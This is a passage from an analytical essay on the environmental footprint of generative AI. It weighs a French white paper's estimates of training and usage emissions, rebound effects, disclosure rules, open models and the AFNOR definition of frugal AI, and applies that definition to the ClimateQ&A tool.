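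The training figure is probably too low. When researchers widened the scope for BLOOM to include the whole data centre, the manufacture of the hardware and the test runs during development, its emissions rose from 30 tonnes to about 124. The volunteers apply the same multiple to GPT-3 and get roughly 2,200 tonnes, while warning that the method does not strictly transfer. That would cut the ratio for January from 18 to under 5. (Their flight comparisons are less careful. They equate 552 tonnes with 200 return trips between Paris and New York, and 2,200 tonnes with 1,600 trips, so four times the emissions become eight times the flights.)

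Neither estimate covers water, minerals or biodiversity, and the volunteers say the 246 tonnes for servers greatly underestimates the equipment in a data centre.

### The argument for using less

The chapter's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a service is popular, using the model does more harm than training it.
2. Technical savings will not bring the total down by themselves, because of rebound effects.
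3. People therefore need to limit their use, governments need to make companies disclose their impacts, and developers need to share open models.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how many people use the model. BLOOM's server used 50.8 kWh a day in the trial, and at that rate it would have taken 23 years to match the electricity used in training. Usbek & Rica cites an estimate by the researcher Sasha Luccioni that using a model consumes more energy than training it after 200 to 600 million requests. By December 2024, ChatGPT was receiving more than a billion messages a day.

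Company figures published since then put the energy used per request lower. In August 2025 Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps, about a sixteenth of the volunteers' figure. At that rate, ChatGPT's use in January 2023 would have caused about 550 tonnes of emissions, matching those from training after one month. Google's figure describes newer chips and software, so the true value for 2023 was presumably higher. It also covers only text, and generating video or running an agent for hours takes far more energy. The 18 to 1 ratio is therefore unreliable, but the premise is sound for a service of ChatGPT's size.

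The second premise can only be about totals, because the chapter's own evidence shows that technical choices can matter a great deal. Training BLOOM emitted about 18 times less carbon than training GPT-3, because it used a third of the electricity and took place in France, where the grid emits much less carbon per kWh.

A rebound effect occurs when something becomes cheaper or more efficient and people respond by using more of it. If the energy per request falls to a tenth, total energy use halves when people make five times as many requests and doubles when they make twenty times as many. The economist William Stanley Jevons described such an increase in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were raising Britain's use of coal.

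The volunteers' main example of the rebound effect is road transport, where European emissions rose by 25 percent between 1990 and 2005 although vehicles had become more efficient. This does not isolate the effect, since people also drive more as they grow richer. In an example closer to AI, video meetings save travel, but AI summaries give people a reason to record and store meetings they would not have kept before.

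Efficiency gains have not stopped total energy consumption from rising. Google reported that the energy used for its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Yet world data-centre consumption rose from 300–380 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) in 2023 to 415 TWh in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by the consultancy Sopra Steria (2025). The agency projected 945 TWh for 2030. In the University of Montpellier's *AI's Energy Hunger*, Edmond Baranes also expects consumption to keep rising even as better chips and algorithms improve efficiency.

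The newest European figures come from a map that Data For Good published on 3 December 2026 with the consultancy Hubblo and the journalists of Investigate Europe. Kloetzli (2026) reports in *« Data center bombs »* that the map covers 2,129 working data centres with a capacity of about 15 gigawatts and 817 announced sites with another 102 gigawatts. If companies built them all, consumption would rise from 77 to 656 TWh a year, more than mainland France used in 2025. Half of the working centres are below 3 megawatts, while half of the announced ones exceed 60.

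That condition may well not be met. If it were, Europe alone would use more than two-thirds of what the International Energy Agency projected for the whole world in 2030. Either that projection is badly out of date or companies will not build many of these sites by then, and probably both are partly true. Welgryn presented the figures as estimates. Data centres are also used for much besides AI.

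A rising total also does not prove that rebound is the cause. Many people took up chatbots because they suddenly became useful, and might have done so even if each answer had used more energy. Nobody knows how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains, so the rebound cannot be measured. The evidence does support the weaker claim that demand has so far grown faster than efficiency, which is enough for the volunteers' argument.

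### Four levers

Data For Good proposes four levers: technical optimisation, restraint in use, regulation and open models. It expects only a limited contribution from optimisation.

People can use less AI and still get what they need. The volunteers suggest ordinary search engines and templates where these are enough, and smaller models for simple tasks. Their best example is a website that showed portraits of people who do not exist. It generated one picture per second and showed it to everyone visiting at that moment, so the computing needed to generate pictures did not grow with the audience.

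In a 2026 report, volunteer researchers for the French association Green IT expect AI's environmental impacts to grow six- or sevenfold between 2025 and 2030, and consider lower use the only effective short-term remedy, according to Carenews' *Eaux, ressources, climat* (2026). They also look beyond carbon, filling a gap left in 2023. Global warming accounts for 35 percent of the impacts they studied, followed by damage to aquatic environments from excess nutrients (23 percent) and the depletion of minerals, metals and fossil fuels (19 percent). The study covers only data centres, not networks or users' devices. At least one of the researchers is a professional advocate of digital restraint, so the conclusion that use should fall is unsurprising.

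Companies seem unlikely to restrain themselves. The white paper cites an Ekimetrics survey of 314 business leaders, who were hesitant about generative AI. They wanted to know more about how it works and to have guarantees on personal data and economic performance. The environment was not among the obstacles listed.

The case for disclosure rules is the best supported. Café IA (2025), a French teaching module, describes a glaring lack of data and of a shared method for measuring AI's footprint. Voluntary figures do not solve this, because companies calculate them differently. Google's 0.24 Wh comes with a figure of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, which credits the company for the clean energy it buys. At the world average carbon intensity, the same electricity would cause about 0.09 grams. In July 2025, the French company Mistral published a figure of 1.14 grams for a page-long answer from its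 largest model, but it counted more of the life cycle. Comparing 0.03 with 1.14 therefore shows more about accounting methods than about the two models. Kloetzli reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope obtained a confidentiality clause in the European rules on data centres.

Open models fit the argument for frugal AI least well. The volunteers favour them because developers who can reuse a model do not need to train another. But if use does more harm than training, reuse reduces only the smaller part of the harm. The chapter also concedes that once a model is open, nobody can estimate the total impact of its use. A better reason to support open models is that an organisation can choose a small one and run it on a clean grid.

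### Small costs and large benefits

Critics of this argument can use the volunteers' own numbers. Someone who makes 15 requests a day, at 3.96 Wh each, causes about 9 kilograms of CO2 equivalent in a year, roughly as much as driving a car 40 kilometres. Google's energy figure would put the total below a kilogram. Driving, heating and flights matter far more to a person's emissions than using a chatbot. AI may also prevent more emissions than it causes. Boursorama's *Derrière l'empreinte carbone de l'IA, un possible outil pour le climat* (2026) points to better electricity grids and weather forecasts, though building data centres is increasing the technology sector's emissions.

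One of two good replies follows from Alves da Costa's "50 nuances". Programs that forecast the weather or the demand for jackets are mostly specialised systems, and their benefits do not offset the footprint of a chatbot that writes birthday rhymes. Each use needs its own justification, which matters because a company that sells both kinds has an incentive to advertise the specialised systems when people ask about the chatbot.

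The other reply is that AI's largest effects may lie outside data centres and can be harmful too, even when the tool itself has a tiny footprint. The volunteers imagine that personalised AI advertising sells 100 extra televisions a day on Amazon. If each television causes 400 kilograms of emissions over its lifetime, a year's extra sales would cause about 14,600 tonnes, some 26 times as much as training GPT-3. Nobody has measured those sales, and the booklet does not show how Patagonia's unmade clothes were counted either.

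The objection holds for individuals, and a campaign to make people feel guilty about each question would be a poor use of time. It is a much weaker argument against scrutinizing large projects. A planned site at Fouju, near Paris, has an estimated capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, more than many nuclear reactors, and it will need land and grid connections however little energy each answer uses.

### Efficient AI and frugal AI

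The French standards body AFNOR published a reference document on frugal AI, AFNOR Spec 2314, in June 2024. The ecology ministry led the work, and Usbek & Rica counts 150 contributors, including the environment agency Ademe and the telecoms regulator Arcep. It is unclear whether Alves da Costa was one of them. An AI service counts as frugal under three conditions:

- Someone has shown that the goal requires AI, and that a solution using fewer resources would not do.
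- The producer, the supplier and the customer all follow good practices to reduce the environmental impact.
- They have questioned the needs and uses in advance, with the aim of staying within planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which human activity risks destabilising the Earth's natural systems.

Efficiency, which means using fewer resources for the same task, is only part of frugal AI. A bank could make a chatbot that tells customers its opening hours more efficient by halving its electricity use, but the frugal solution is to put the hours on a web page. Usbek & Rica's booklet calls a locally run system frugal because it is local, but a local system can be just as unnecessary as a distant one. The white paper's volunteers came closer to the definition a year before it appeared, when they told data scientists to question a project's usefulness before estimating its impacts.

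ClimateQ&A is a hard case for this definition. What follows is an independent test, not an assessment by AFNOR, Ekimetrics or Alves da Costa.

The tool does well on good practices, and Ekimetrics estimated its emissions at under half a gram per question. The volunteers' assumptions for ChatGPT imply about 1.7 grams per request, more than three times as much for a similar service, though Alves da Costa worked on both projects in the same year. Even at the higher figure, 30,000 questions would produce about 50 kilograms of emissions, far less than the 3,700 kilograms the volunteers attribute to making a single AI server.

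The need for the large model is harder to establish. People clearly need help with the reports, but the search finds the relevant passages before the model writes anything. Those passages, with their page numbers, might be enough for someone who wants one fact, and showing only those would use less energy. The written answer adds a great deal when someone needs an explanation in plain language, or in a language the reports haven't been translated into. About a quarter of the questions that Liu and colleagues studied asked for a fact, so the search alone might have served a sizeable minority of users.

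On its positive impact page, Ekimetrics presents ClimateQ&A as a tool that answers thousands of questions. This shows demand but not need, since people will ask a free chatbot questions whether or not a search box would have answered them. The company could test the need by showing some users only the source passages and asking whether they still wanted a written answer. Until someone does that, ClimateQ&A can be called a light and fairly efficient service, but its frugality is unproven.
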